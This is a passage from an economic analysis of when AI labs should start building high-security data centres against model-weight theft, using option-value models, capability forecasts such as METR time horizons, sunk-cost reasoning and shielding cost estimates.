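In this example, the cost of construction affects the deadline less than the loss of productivity does. Doubling the cost of the site would move the deadline only from the 10.5th to the 13.5th percentile, while doubling running costs and lost productivity would move it to the 18th. A lab that wants to know how long it can wait should therefore find out how much isolation slows its researchers, as Anthropic is trying to do with its prototypes.

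The formula is an approximation that works best for short lead times, because it treats m and d as if the lab paid them on the start date. A more exact version multiplies rK by e^(rL), which raises the ratio from 10.5 to 11.8 per cent for a three-year lead time. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in d.

More uncertainty about the arrival date brings the deadline for starting forward. Suppose a lab with a three-year lead time has a forecast that is a bell curve centred on a date four years away. If the lab were certain of that date, it could wait another year before starting. If the standard deviation is one year, the site should open by the 10.5th percentile of the forecast, which is 2.75 years away, so the lab should have started three months ago. If the standard deviation is two years, that percentile is about a year and a half away, and the lab should have started about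 a year and a half ago.

However, the rule assumes that the lab's forecast will stay the same while it waits. If better information is on the way, the lab has another reason to wait, provided the information will come early enough to act on.

### An invented lab with different lead times

An invented example shows how learning and lead time interact. All figures are illustrative, and costs are undiscounted and in millions of dollars. A lab is considering a secure site that costs 1,000. There is a 0.4 probability that its models will reach the threshold capability in year 2. Otherwise, they will reach it much later, when a better design will cost 600 and the lab will have plenty of time to build it. The lab will learn which case holds after one year. Each year of exposure costs 4,000.

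With a lead time of six months, starting now costs 1,000. If the lab waits a year, it can still open the site six months before the threshold capability arrives, so it avoids any exposure. It then pays 1,000 with a probability of 0.4 and 600 with a probability of 0.6, for an expected cost of 760, so the option value of waiting is 240.

With a lead time of three years, a site started now opens in year 3. If the threshold capability arrives in year 2, the lab is exposed for one year. The expected cost of starting now is 1,000 + 0.4 × 4,000 = 2,600. If the lab waits a year, the site opens in year 4 and the exposure lasts two years. The expected cost of waiting is 0.4 × (1,000 + 8,000) + 0.6 × 600 = 3,960.

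| Lead time | Start now | Wait a year | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1,000 | 760 | Wait |
| 12 months | 1,000 | 760 | Wait |
| 18 months | 1,000 | 1,560 | Start now |
| 24 months | 1,000 | 2,360 | Start now |
| 36 months | 2,600 | 3,960 | Start now |
| 48 months | 4,200 | 5,560 | Start now |

If the lead time is 12 months or less, a lab can wait for the news at the end of year 1 and still finish before the possible arrival in year 2, so waiting adds no exposure. Each month beyond 12 adds a month of expected exposure, which costs 0.4 × 4,000 / 12, or about 133. The lab gains 240 by waiting, which equals about 1.8 months of this cost, so waiting stops being worthwhile at a lead time of about 14 months. Most estimates of the lead time for high security are longer than that.

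The 14 months depend less on the size of the loss than one might expect.

| Yearly cost of exposure | Lead time at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 12.9 months |
| 4,000 | 13.8 months |
| 2,000 | 15.6 months |
| 1,000 | 19.2 months |
| 600 | 24 months |
| Less than 600 | Waiting always pays |

A lab that is unsure whether a year of exposure would cost it 2,000 or 8,000 can still make the right choice for most lead times, but it needs a better estimate of the time between the news and the earliest plausible arrival. The result also changes little if a late arrival of the threshold capability would force the lab to scrap a site built now and pay 600 for the better design. Starting now would then cost 1,360 with a short lead time, and waiting would stop being cheaper at a lead time of 16.5 months.

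If the lead time is more than two years, the lab is already too late to avoid all exposure, and waiting a year costs it 1,360 more than starting now, however much longer the lead time is. Cutting the lead time from three years to two is still worth up to 1,600 to the lab, which is more than the site itself costs. The lab could do this by buying a site that already has power, for example, or an existing building.

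### Lead times that overrun

A lab also doesn't know exactly how long its site will take to build. Jeon compared a firm that knows its lead time with one whose lead time is uncertain but the same on average. He proved that the uncertain lead time always makes the firm invest sooner and raises its value. This happens because, with discounting, profits gain more present value by arriving two years early than they lose by arriving two years late.

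Jeon and Nishihara (2024), in *Certainty Equivalent and Uncertainty Premium of Time-to-Build*, show how to convert an uncertain lead time into a certain one of equal value. If a is the discount rate minus the growth rate of profits, the equivalent lead time is roughly

average − a × variance / 2

Suppose a project takes either one year or five, with equal odds. The average is three years and the variance is 4. If a is 10 per cent, the project is worth as much as one that takes 2.8 years for certain.

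For the invented lab, the same kind of uncertainty does harm. If the lead time is certainly two years, starting now costs 1,000, because the site opens just in time. If the lead time is equally likely to be one year or three, the expected cost rises to 1,800, because the lab would have an even chance of a year's exposure if the threshold capability arrived in year 2. An early opening doesn't offset a late one, because the lab gains nothing from having the site before it needs it. Starting now is still better than waiting, which costs 2,360 in both cases.

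Under the deadline rule, a lab with an uncertain lead time should start once the chance that the threshold capability will arrive before the site opens reaches 10.5 per cent. If the arrival date is certain and the lead time is equally likely to be anything between two and four years, the lab should start about 3.8 years before the arrival date, although the average lead time is only three years. Jeon's firm also invests sooner when its lead time is uncertain, but only because the uncertainty makes its project more valuable.

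Projects with unusual safety requirements can overrun badly. Jeon and Nishihara describe the Olkiluoto 3 nuclear reactor in Finland, which builders began in 2005, planned to finish in 2009 and completed in 2022. Work on a similar reactor at Flamanville in France began in 2007, with a target completion date of 2012, and was still under way in 2024. A secure data centre is much simpler than a reactor, but both add rare, strict requirements to ordinary construction. A lab that treats the builder's planned date as the average completion date is therefore probably too optimistic.

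Lead times can also lengthen when many buyers want the same thing. Jeon cites Oh and Yoon's study of the 2000s US housing boom, when construction bottlenecks made homes take longer to build. Labs may face similar delays if they all order secure sites and protected chips once the threshold capability looks close. Suppose the invented lab would need 12 months to build if it ordered today but 18 months if it ordered a year from now. Waiting would then cost 1,560 instead of 760, and starting now would be better.

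### Holding the model back

The exposure figures assume that the lab trains its model on schedule even if the site isn't ready. But the lab could delay training until the site opens. There would then be no model above the threshold capability to steal, and the only harm to the lab from a late site would be the delay.

Accounting for this objection changes the invented lab's expected costs a lot. The table shows those costs with a three-year lead time if the lab holds the model back whenever the site is late.

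| Yearly cost of holding the model back | Start now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 2,360 |
| 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,560 |
| 600 | 1,240 | 1,240 |
| 300 | 1,120 | 1,000 |
| Lab doesn't hold it back (exposure costs 4,000) | 2,600 | 3,960 |

Even with a three-year lead time, the lab should wait if holding the model back costs less than 600 a year. If the yearly cost of holding back is lower than d, the lab can use it in place of d in the deadline rule. At a cost of 1,000 a year, the site should open by the 42nd percentile of the forecast instead of the 10.5th. Below 420 a year, the site would never be worth building, because the site would cost more each year than the lab loses by doing without the model.

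A lab that can hold its models back with little loss has much less reason to build security early. To do this, it must either not have the model at all or lock the weights away and stop using them, because a thief can also steal an unreleased model. This is a serious sacrifice if the model is mainly valuable for the lab's own research. The lab may also learn that a model has passed the capability threshold only after training and testing it, so some exposure is hard to avoid.

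Open-weight models are only about four months behind, so a lab that stopped improving its models for a year would probably fall behind these free models unless the whole industry slowed down. This competition is why Anthropic won't promise to stop on its own.

Majd and Pindyck warn that the cost of delay is not fixed when rivals can enter the market. A firm then has to work out its own best plan and its rivals' together. Suppose that holding back for a year costs a lab 500 if its main rivals do the same and 5,000 if they don't. If its exposure is 4,000 a year, the lab should hold back if it sees at least a 22 per cent chance that its rivals will too. But part of the harm from a theft falls on others. If the lab counts only 1,500 of the 4,000 as its own loss, it will hold back only if it is at least 78 per cent sure that its rivals will. A lab may sincerely plan to hold its model back and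 still prefer to take the risk when the time comes.

Starting early makes the plan more credible because the lab has to hold back for less time. The invented lab would have to hold back for one year if it started a three-year site now, and for two if it waited. The second year may well cost more than the first, since customers and researchers will leave if the lab falls far enough behind. If each year costs 500, waiting costs slightly less than starting now, 1,160 against 1,200. If the first year costs 500 and the second 3,000, waiting costs 2,160 and starting now still costs 1,200. This fits Chronopoulos and colleagues' result that a firm shuts down more readily when a new control is on the way.

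A government could also require every lab to keep such models inside secure sites. Rivals would then have to hold back as well, so a lab would lose much less by doing so. Jeon's study of regulation suggests that a well-prepared lab could lose nothing under such a rule. He considers a ban on selling a new product until a fixed date. If the firm's factory won't be ready by then anyway, the ban doesn't change the firm's decision or reduce its value. A security rule would end for each lab when its own site opened, not on a fixed date, so it wouldn't hurt a lab whose site opened before its models reached the threshold capability.

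Under such a rule, the site would bring in the income from the models the lab could run inside it, so the profit models would fit the lab much better. A lab might still choose to wait for better information, but it would mostly be risking its own income rather than harm to others from a theft.

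## What better capability forecasts are worth

A lab that doesn't know when its models will reach the threshold capability can try to find out before it builds. A better forecast is worth something only if it changes what the lab does. The value of information is the difference between the cost a lab should expect if it decides without the forecast and the cost it should expect if it sees the forecast first:

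value of information = min_d E[C(d,θ)] − E[ min_d E[C(d,θ) | s] ]

Here d is the lab's decision, θ the unknown arrival date, C the cost given d and θ, and s the forecast. Like quasi-option value, the value of information is never negative. It is zero if the lab would make the same decision whatever the forecast.

To have a site ready on the arrival date, a lab must start building one lead time earlier. News that comes after that start date can still make the lab hurry, but it comes too late to avoid exposure entirely.

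The invented lab can build a site now for 1,000 (all figures are illustrative and in millions of dollars). It puts the probability that the capability arrives in year 2 at 0.4, and otherwise it needs only a cheaper site, for 600, much later. If its lead time is more than 14 months, it should start now unless it has a better forecast. A perfect forecast today would have a 0.6 probability of saving it 400, for an expected saving of 240. The cost of a theft doesn't affect that figure, because the lab would build now anyway and the forecast can only spare it an unnecessary expense. Cutting the lead time from three years to two would be worth up to 1,600, more than six times as much.

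### How accurate a forecast has to be

Now suppose the lead time is six months and a forecast comes after one year, but it is right only with probability a, whether the arrival is early or late. If it wrongly says "late", the lab builds only in year 2, when its models reach the threshold, and suffers half a year of exposure. That brings its cost to 3,000. If the forecast wrongly says "early", the lab pays 1,000 for a site when 600 would have been enough. The expected cost of waiting is

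0.4 × [1,000a + 3,000(1 − a)] + 0.6 × [600a + 1,000(1 − a)] = 1,800 − 1,040a

Starting now costs 1,000, so the gain from waiting is 240 with a perfect forecast but only 32 with one that is right 80 per cent of the time. The gain disappears when accuracy falls below about 77 per cent, compared with 72 per cent in Gordon and colleagues' consultants example. Longer lead times raise this threshold because each wrong forecast of "late" then costs more.

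| Lead time | Accuracy above which waiting pays | Gain from waiting at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 63% | 176 |
| 6 months | 77% | 136 |
| 9 months | 83% | 96 |
| 12 months | 87% | 56 |
| 13 months | 94% | None |
| 14 months or more | Waiting never pays | None |

With a six-month lead time, the lab should build unless it thinks the chance of an early arrival is below one in six. Its initial estimate is 40 per cent, so a "late" forecast changes the decision only if it is reliable enough to bring that estimate below one in six.

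Missing an early arrival costs the lab 2,000, while a false alarm costs 400. If a forecaster catches every early arrival but raises a false alarm in half of the late cases, waiting for the forecast costs 880, which is less than building now. If a forecaster never raises a false alarm but misses half of the early arrivals, waiting costs 1,160. A lab should therefore ask how often a forecaster has been surprised by fast progress before it asks about overall accuracy.

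### News about the date and news about the defence

A lab may also learn which defence it will need. Suppose it is certain that it must build now, but there is a 30 per cent chance that the finished site will need different shielding, which would cost 500. A better forecast of the arrival date would save the lab nothing, but knowing the right design today would save it an expected 150.

The requirements may well change, since Thiergart and colleagues expect significant refinement of their draft standard and write that they may revise it if evidence changes their assessment. The draft contains no measures aimed specifically at a lab's own misaligned models. Later versions will probably include some, although Thiergart and colleagues expect these to overlap substantially with the defences against states.

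A lab can learn about security design faster by building prototypes, testing shielding and pressing for answers to the draft's open questions, but it learns about the arrival date mostly by waiting to see what the next models can do. For a lab that expects to build in any case, an extra month of design work may be worth more than an extra month of forecasting.

### What METR's measurements can tell a lab

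The best-known yardstick for the arrival date comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR estimates how long human experts take over each of a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and lets the model try them. It then fits a curve for the probability that the model succeeds:

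p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so a lab can choose the horizon it thinks corresponds to the threshold capability and extrapolate the trend to estimate when models will reach it.

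The date depends heavily on which trend the lab extends. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and increased the number of tasks that take a human eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and estimates for individual models changed by between −57 and +55 per cent. For illustration, the table uses a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of human work, as the threshold and starts from the 5.3 hours that METR measured for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

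| Trend | Doubling time | Months to a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2023, old tasks | 165 days | 27 |
| Since 2023, new tasks | 131 days | 21 |
| Since 2024, old tasks | 109 days | 18 |
| Since 2024, new tasks | 89 days | 14 |

These dates span more than a year, although all four trends come from the same organisation and use largely the same models and tasks.

Errors in the horizons themselves matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a November reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. A systematic error in those times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. At 131 days per doubling, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date a given horizon is reached by about five months. In an analysis published in March, METR (2026)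 found that reasonable alternative curves changed the 50 per cent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by a factor of about 1.5.

However, a doubling of the time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take a human two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

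More tasks make the measurements more precise. With the old set, the upper end of METR's range for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate, and with the new one it was 2.3 times. At 131 days per doubling, that reduces the upward uncertainty from about nine months of progress to five. But models soon became too capable for the new tasks as well. Since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported in November that the abilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure. The measurements are thus least reliable for the strongest models, which are closest to the threshold.

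METR's update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. A model that replaces researchers needs this kind of judgement, so a trend based on tasks that a computer can check may predict the threshold too early.

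*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent reliability, the horizons implied by METR's measurements were 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. At 131 days per doubling, a factor of 33 is a lag of about 22 months, and Naam finds that the gap is growing. This comparison is the strongest quantitative argument for later dates, since it rests on real work. It is not conclusive, because AI can speed up research a great deal without finishing long tasks on its own.

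### How earlier forecasts turned out

Epoch AI checked what 421 people, most of them early in their careers and expecting rapid progress, had predicted for the end of 2025.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench; human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
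| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity competitions (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasts were good on most benchmarks. Among the benchmarks, they were worst on cybersecurity, the skill closest to what a thief would use. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. A lab therefore can't use a good record on next year's benchmarks to decide whose arrival date to believe. Human-level machines will arrive only once, so nobody can directly measure whether a forecaster reaches the 77 per cent that the invented lab needs.

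Over the longer period to October 2026, forecasters mostly underestimated AI progress, which is the more harmful error for a lab deciding when to invest in security. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Todd's own forecast for AI's FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 was 32 per cent, but the score had reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

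The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in public more often than most. It wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which China steals model weights. In February 2026 its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* concluded that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and the group's timelines had lengthened during 2025. Todd reports that by August the group's estimate of the pace was 70 to 90 per cent. Its expected dates also moved.

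| When | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that can replace a lab's software engineers is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | The same median is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo sees a 50 per cent chance of an AI that can replace a lab's researchers before 2029 |
| November 2026 | The whole team expects such an AI in 2027 |

The April date comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The last revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. The update converts this into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone.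 Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4 per cent even in the group's most aggressive model.

A forecast that can be so wrong three months ahead is unlikely to be very accurate a year ahead. But this is one surprise, and it is based on an estimate with a wide range. The new date also applies only if nobody deliberately slows AI development.

### How disagreement affects the decision

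Under the deadline rule, the site in the earlier example should open before the chance of arrival exceeds 10.5 per cent. The decision therefore depends on the early end of the forecast, while published forecasts usually give a median. A lab doesn't have to decide who is right about the most likely date.

Suppose a lab with a 27-month lead time had applied this rule in August 2026. A site started then would open in November 2028, and Kokotajlo gave nearly even odds that AI able to replace researchers would exist by about that time. Suppose a sceptic gave it no chance. The lab should have waited only if it gave Kokotajlo's view less than about a fifth of the weight, which would put the combined probability below the rule's 10.5 per cent threshold.

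Most labs that took both views seriously should therefore have started in August, and the large revision in November would not have changed that decision. It could still have changed others, such as whether to pay extra for a building that is ready sooner. A sceptical argument supports waiting only if it makes an early arrival very unlikely, which takes more than showing that the median date is too early.

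### Whether uncertainty narrows before the start date

News narrows a forecast on average. If T is the arrival date and s the news, then

Var(T) = E[Var(T | s)] + Var(E[T | s])

so the spread that the forecaster expects to remain after the news is never larger than the spread today. A particular piece of news can still widen it. Asked whether a year of data would make its forecast more certain, the AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, but that signs of slower progress might leave the group less confident, because the forecast would then spread over more years.

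The range of likely arrival dates may also narrow late. Suppose, for illustration, that AI progresses towards a fixed threshold at a known average speed with random ups and downs. The standard deviation of the arrival date is then proportional to the square root of the expected time left. If the standard deviation is two years when the threshold is four years away, it is still 1.7 years when the threshold is three years away, and one year when it is one year away. A lab that needs three years to put security in place therefore has to decide when the standard deviation has fallen by only about an eighth.

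In practice the threshold isn't fixed either. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) point out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an AI that can replace software engineers, or whether any finite horizon does. Waiting does little to settle that question until models are capable enough to try the work.

The forecasts of 2026 fit this pattern. In February the AI Futures Project guessed that it would be hard to know with confidence by the end of the year whether a takeoff, its term for the rapid progress that follows full automation of coding, would begin in 2027. In November, with about 14 months to go, its members put the chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

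### Forecast dates and security targets

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, gives March 2028 as the company's target for having an automated AI researcher. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI believes it met its previous goal, an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, on schedule in September 2026.

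Even if everything goes to plan, the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 barely overlaps with OpenAI's. The next table uses the illustrative building times from the earlier schedule to show when a lab would have to start.

| How the lab builds | Months to opening | Latest start for arrival in December 2027 | For March 2028 | For December 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything new, including chips | 39 | September 2024 | December 2024 | September 2027 |
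| Chips already on sale | 33 | March 2025 | June 2025 | March 2028 |
| Also a site that has power | 27 | September 2025 | December 2025 | September 2028 |
| Also a converted building | 18 | June 2026 | September 2026 | June 2029 |

The dates by which a lab had to start to be ready for either of the two earlier arrivals have all passed. A new forecast that confirmed one of those arrivals could no longer help a lab decide when to start, but it could help the lab estimate its exposure or decide how long to hold a model back. If arrival is not until the end of 2030, a lab still has between nine months and two and a half years to decide. The forecasts worth paying for are therefore those that can show convincingly that arrival before 2029 or 2030 is very unlikely.

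The Task Force's plan to let labs switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to would make forecasts much more valuable. A lab that had finished the slow work could wait until September 2027 and still be ready in March 2028. Its remaining lead time would be six months, as in the invented example, where a forecast only has to be right 77 per cent of the time.

### Arguments for waiting

Todd found that company leaders' forecasts were slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. If the same ratio applies to OpenAI's target, which was 18 months away when OpenAI restated it, the automated researcher will arrive between March 2028 and March 2031. This weakens the case for hurrying, but by less than it seems. If every date in that range is equally likely, the 10.5th percentile is July 2028, which is 19 months after December 2026 and barely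 leaves enough time for the fastest plan in the table.

Changing requirements are a better reason to wait, but only for the parts they affect, such as the shielding. They are no reason to put off acquiring a site with power, which the lab will need under almost any version of the standard.

AI may also make security cheaper. OpenAI expects more capable systems to help secure critical infrastructure and develop new protective measures. But for the invented lab with a two-year lead time, waiting a year adds an expected 1,600 in exposure, while the whole site costs 1,000, so the lab should start now even if AI would make the site free in a year. Waiting would be better if AI cut the building time from 24 months to less than 14 within that year. AI can probably speed up software development that much, but it is much less likely to do so for transformers and chip factories.

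Waiting is also easier for a lab that loses little by holding its model back, and OpenAI has published some evidence on the size of that loss. In August 2026 it required its Astra model to run in more secure research environments, and the computing power it devoted to models of that class fell by 59 per cent in the following week. Other models used about 85 per cent of the freed computing power, so the restriction left little hardware idle. OpenAI's figures don't measure how much progress it lost by using Astra less.

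### Signals that come after the start date

A lab might plan to build only once it has a clear sign that the threshold is near. This avoids false alarms, but the sign may come too late. With a six-month lead time, waiting for a clear sign is better for the hypothetical lab than building now only if the sign would come in time in at least 70 per cent of the cases where the threshold arrives early. With a 12-month lead time, the figure is 85 per cent.

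Recent signs of dangerous capabilities have been late or unclear. OpenAI's researchers were already using Astra when the company found preliminary evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities and restricted it. OpenAI could move the model to more secure environments quickly because it already had them. A lab that had to build them first would have had to leave the model exposed or restrict its use until they were ready.

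Anthropic's case is harder to interpret. METR's central estimate of a doubled pace, mostly due to AI, is about the level at which Anthropic's policy recommends security roughly in line with SL4. If the estimate is right, the company was already near its threshold in October 2026, while outside observers placed the leading labs at about SL3. But METR reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might help competitors, so other labs and governments can't use it to time their own investments.

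## Sunk costs in facilities and hardware

A lab that has already started building faces a different decision from one that has not. It has spent part of the money and done some of the work, and it might now prefer a different design. Economists call money that a firm can't recover a sunk cost, whether the firm has already spent it or has yet to commit it. When deciding whether to continue, the lab should ignore what it has already spent but count any unrecoverable costs still to come.

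Pindyck (2005), in *Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust*, calls past sunk costs "essentially irrelevant" to a firm's ongoing decisions and prospective ones "quite relevant". A firm can't change what it has already spent, but it can still avoid a cost it hasn't committed to. If it could never get that money back, it has a reason to wait for more information before spending it.

### Money already spent and money still to commit

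Suppose a lab has spent $600 million on a secure site that costs $1 billion. It then learns that its models will reach the threshold capability much later than it feared, by which time a better design will cost $600 million. If the lab hadn't started building, it would wait and pay $600 million instead of $1 billion. Because it has already spent $600 million, its decision now depends on what the remaining $400 million would buy.

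| What else is true | Cost of finishing | Cost of stopping and building later | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current design will still do | 400 | 600 | Finish |
| The lab could sell the half-built site for 250 | 400 | 350 | Stop |
| The finished site would need changes costing 500 | 900 | 600 | Stop |

None of these sums includes the 600 already spent. That spending matters only because it cut the cost of finishing from 1,000 to 400, which is why the lab should complete a site that it would not start today. If the lab can sell the half-built site for 250, that amount is not a sunk cost and counts in favour of stopping.

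In the second case, stopping is better by only 50, and that assumes the lab is sure about the late arrival. Earlier spending also shortens the time left to finish. A lab that is 20 months into a three-year project has 16 months left, while a lab that stops and then changes its mind has to wait the full three years again. If a year of exposure costs 4,000, a chance of just over 1 per cent that stopping would add such a year is enough to make finishing the better choice.

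Past spending lowers the threshold in the deadline rule too. In the earlier example, the site should open before the chance of arrival exceeds 10.5 per cent. If the lab has only 400 left to pay instead of 1,000, the threshold falls to 8.7 per cent, so the lab has slightly less reason to pause.

Pindyck adds that a prospective sunk cost includes both the payment and the option value of waiting, which a firm loses for good when it invests. For the invented lab, the lost option value adds 240 to the 1,000 in cash if the lead time is six months, and nothing if it is more than about 14 months.

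### The sunk-cost fallacy in both directions

People often continue with something because of what they have already paid for it. Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer showed in 1985 that people who had paid full price for a theatre season ticket went to more plays in the first half of the season than people randomly given a discount. A lab makes the same mistake if it completes an outdated site to avoid "wasting" the money already spent, which it cannot recover whether or not it finishes.

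The opposite mistake is to cancel a worthwhile project because its total cost has become embarrassing. Suppose the site would prevent losses worth 1,200, and after the lab has spent 600, the estimated cost of finishing it rises from 400 to 700. The lab should finish the site, because it would be paying 700 for something worth 1,200. A finance department might object to further spending because the total cost is now 1,300, more than the site is worth, but that total includes the 600 already spent.

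An overrun is still useful evidence about future costs. If the first 600 paid for only 40 per cent of the work, the remaining 60 per cent will cost 900 at the same rate, not the 400 left in the original budget. A lab should revise its estimate of the remaining cost before deciding whether to continue, because the old budget can make a bad project look nearly finished. If it also learns that the threshold is far away, it should stop and build the later design for 600.

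A lab may also overapply the lesson about sunk costs and ignore costs it has not yet committed to. An executive who dismisses the cost of a shielded hall as "only money" before signing the contract overlooks that the lab can still keep that money by not signing.

### Choices that expire during construction

Builders can add security to a data centre cheaply for only a limited time during construction. IAPS notes that including security features from the outset is simpler and cheaper than adding them once the data centre is built, and sometimes necessary. The draft SL5 standard likewise requires builders to plan shielding into the building as far as practicable.

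Suppose adding shielding to the plans now costs 300 and a retrofit would cost 1,500. If p is the chance that the lab will need the shielding, a lab that leaves it out expects to pay 1,500p. Adding it now is cheaper if 1,500p exceeds 300, or p is above 20 per cent, so it can be worth adding even if the lab thinks it will probably not need it.

Estimates of the difference vary a lot, and most come from protection against electromagnetic pulse, the burst of energy from a nuclear explosion that can destroy electronics. Shielding against a pulse keeps energy out, while a lab mainly wants to keep its own signals in, but both purposes require a continuous metal enclosure with protected openings for pipes, cables and doors.

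The Defense Nuclear Agency's *Cost Assessment for Shielding of C3 Type Facilities* (1980) estimates the cost of a welded steel shield for a one-storey military communications building, 60 feet wide and 200 feet long. The shield had to weaken signals by a factor of ten billion, the same factor that the draft SL5 standard sets for racks that process model weights. In a new building, it would cost slightly more than $1 million. In an existing building, it would cost about 50 per cent more if builders removed and replaced the interior walls, and about twice as much if they kept them.

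More recent estimates give the cost as a share of the whole project. Best EMP Solutions, a vendor, cites one specialist who puts it at 3–4 per cent for a new facility and 10–20 per cent for a retrofit. Another specialist it cites puts it at 5–10 per cent for a new facility and more than 30 per cent for a retrofit.

| Estimate | Designed in | Retrofit | Chance of need above which designing in pays |
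|---|---|---|---|
| Invented lab | 300 | 1,500 | 20% |
| Defense Nuclear Agency, interior walls replaced | About $1.0 million | About $1.5 million | About 67% |
| Defense Nuclear Agency, interior walls kept | About $1.0 million | About $2.0 million | About 50% |
| First specialist | 3–4% of project | 10–20% | 15–40% |
| Second specialist | 5–10% of project | More than 30% | At most 17–33% |

The 1980 estimate is the most detailed and gives the weakest case for early shielding. It is based on a full design with prices from steel suppliers, and its retrofit costs include demolition and new heating, electrical and plumbing systems. The percentages come from presentations, as reported by a company that sells protection. CISA's *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Protection and Resilience Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure and Equipment* (2019), from the US government's cybersecurity agency, likewise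 put the strongest protection at 1–5 per cent of a new system if planners include it from the start. The guidelines are not independent support, because William Radasky, the first of the vendor's two specialists, was also one of their principal authors.

The 1980 shield cost twice as much as the building around it, while the other estimate is only a few per cent. The figures probably differ mostly because the first is relative to the cost of the building alone, and the second is relative to the cost of a data centre full of AI chips, which is far higher.

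None of the retrofit figures seems to include the income a lab would lose while builders worked in a hall full of expensive chips. At the 1980 ratios, a shield that costs 300 in a new building would cost 450 to 600 in a retrofit. The invented figure of 1,500 therefore assumes that moving the equipment and leaving it idle would cost another 900 or more. That is possible for a large hall, but a lab should check this assumption because the 20 per cent threshold depends on it.

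Including the cost of exposure makes the exact price of a retrofit matter much less. Suppose the lab does not learn that it needs the shielding until its models reach the threshold capability, and the retrofit takes six months. At 4,000 a year, exposure during the retrofit costs 2,000.

| What the lab does during the retrofit | Threshold if the retrofit costs 1,500 | Threshold if it costs 450 |
|---|---|---|
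| Finds out early enough to avoid any exposure | 20% | 67% |
| Holds the model back, at 1,000 a year | 15% | 32% |
| Keeps using the model, exposed | 9% | 12% |

A retrofit may also give worse protection. If builders keep the interior walls, the shield has to follow both sides of each wall, and the 1980 engineers doubted that the standard tests would be conclusive for such a shape. They concluded that retrofits "are to be avoided if possible" and might cost more than a new building.

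A lab is much more likely to need shielding at some point in a building's life than by 2029. The 1980 engineers planned for a shield to last at least 20 years, with inspection, tests and new doors costing about 0.7 per cent of its price a year, so a lab can afford to keep one before it needs it. But a lab that opens five data centres may need only one secure site, and if it chooses that site in advance, it can shield only that building.

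The option to add shielding cheaply expires when the builders need final plans. If that date is three months away, a better forecast of AI capability due in six months will come too late to help. Adamo Security, which builds secure rooms, reports in *Best practices for navigating TEMPEST requirements throughout the project life cycle* that some contractors start work before a government specialist has approved the plan for containing emissions. If the specialist then asks for special fittings in the air ducts to block radio waves, the contractors may face long delays or a complete redesign. The company has an interest in early consultation, but its example fits the 1980 findings.

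Power and cooling systems are also hard to retrofit in ordinary data centres. Industry leaders told Bisnow, a property news outlet, that companies rarely convert older halls for AI because the new equipment needs different cooling and electrical systems and stronger floors. One said retrofitting a hall built five or six years ago was "super expensive" compared with building a new one. A lab that leaves shielding out of a hall today may therefore have to build a second site if it later wants shielding.

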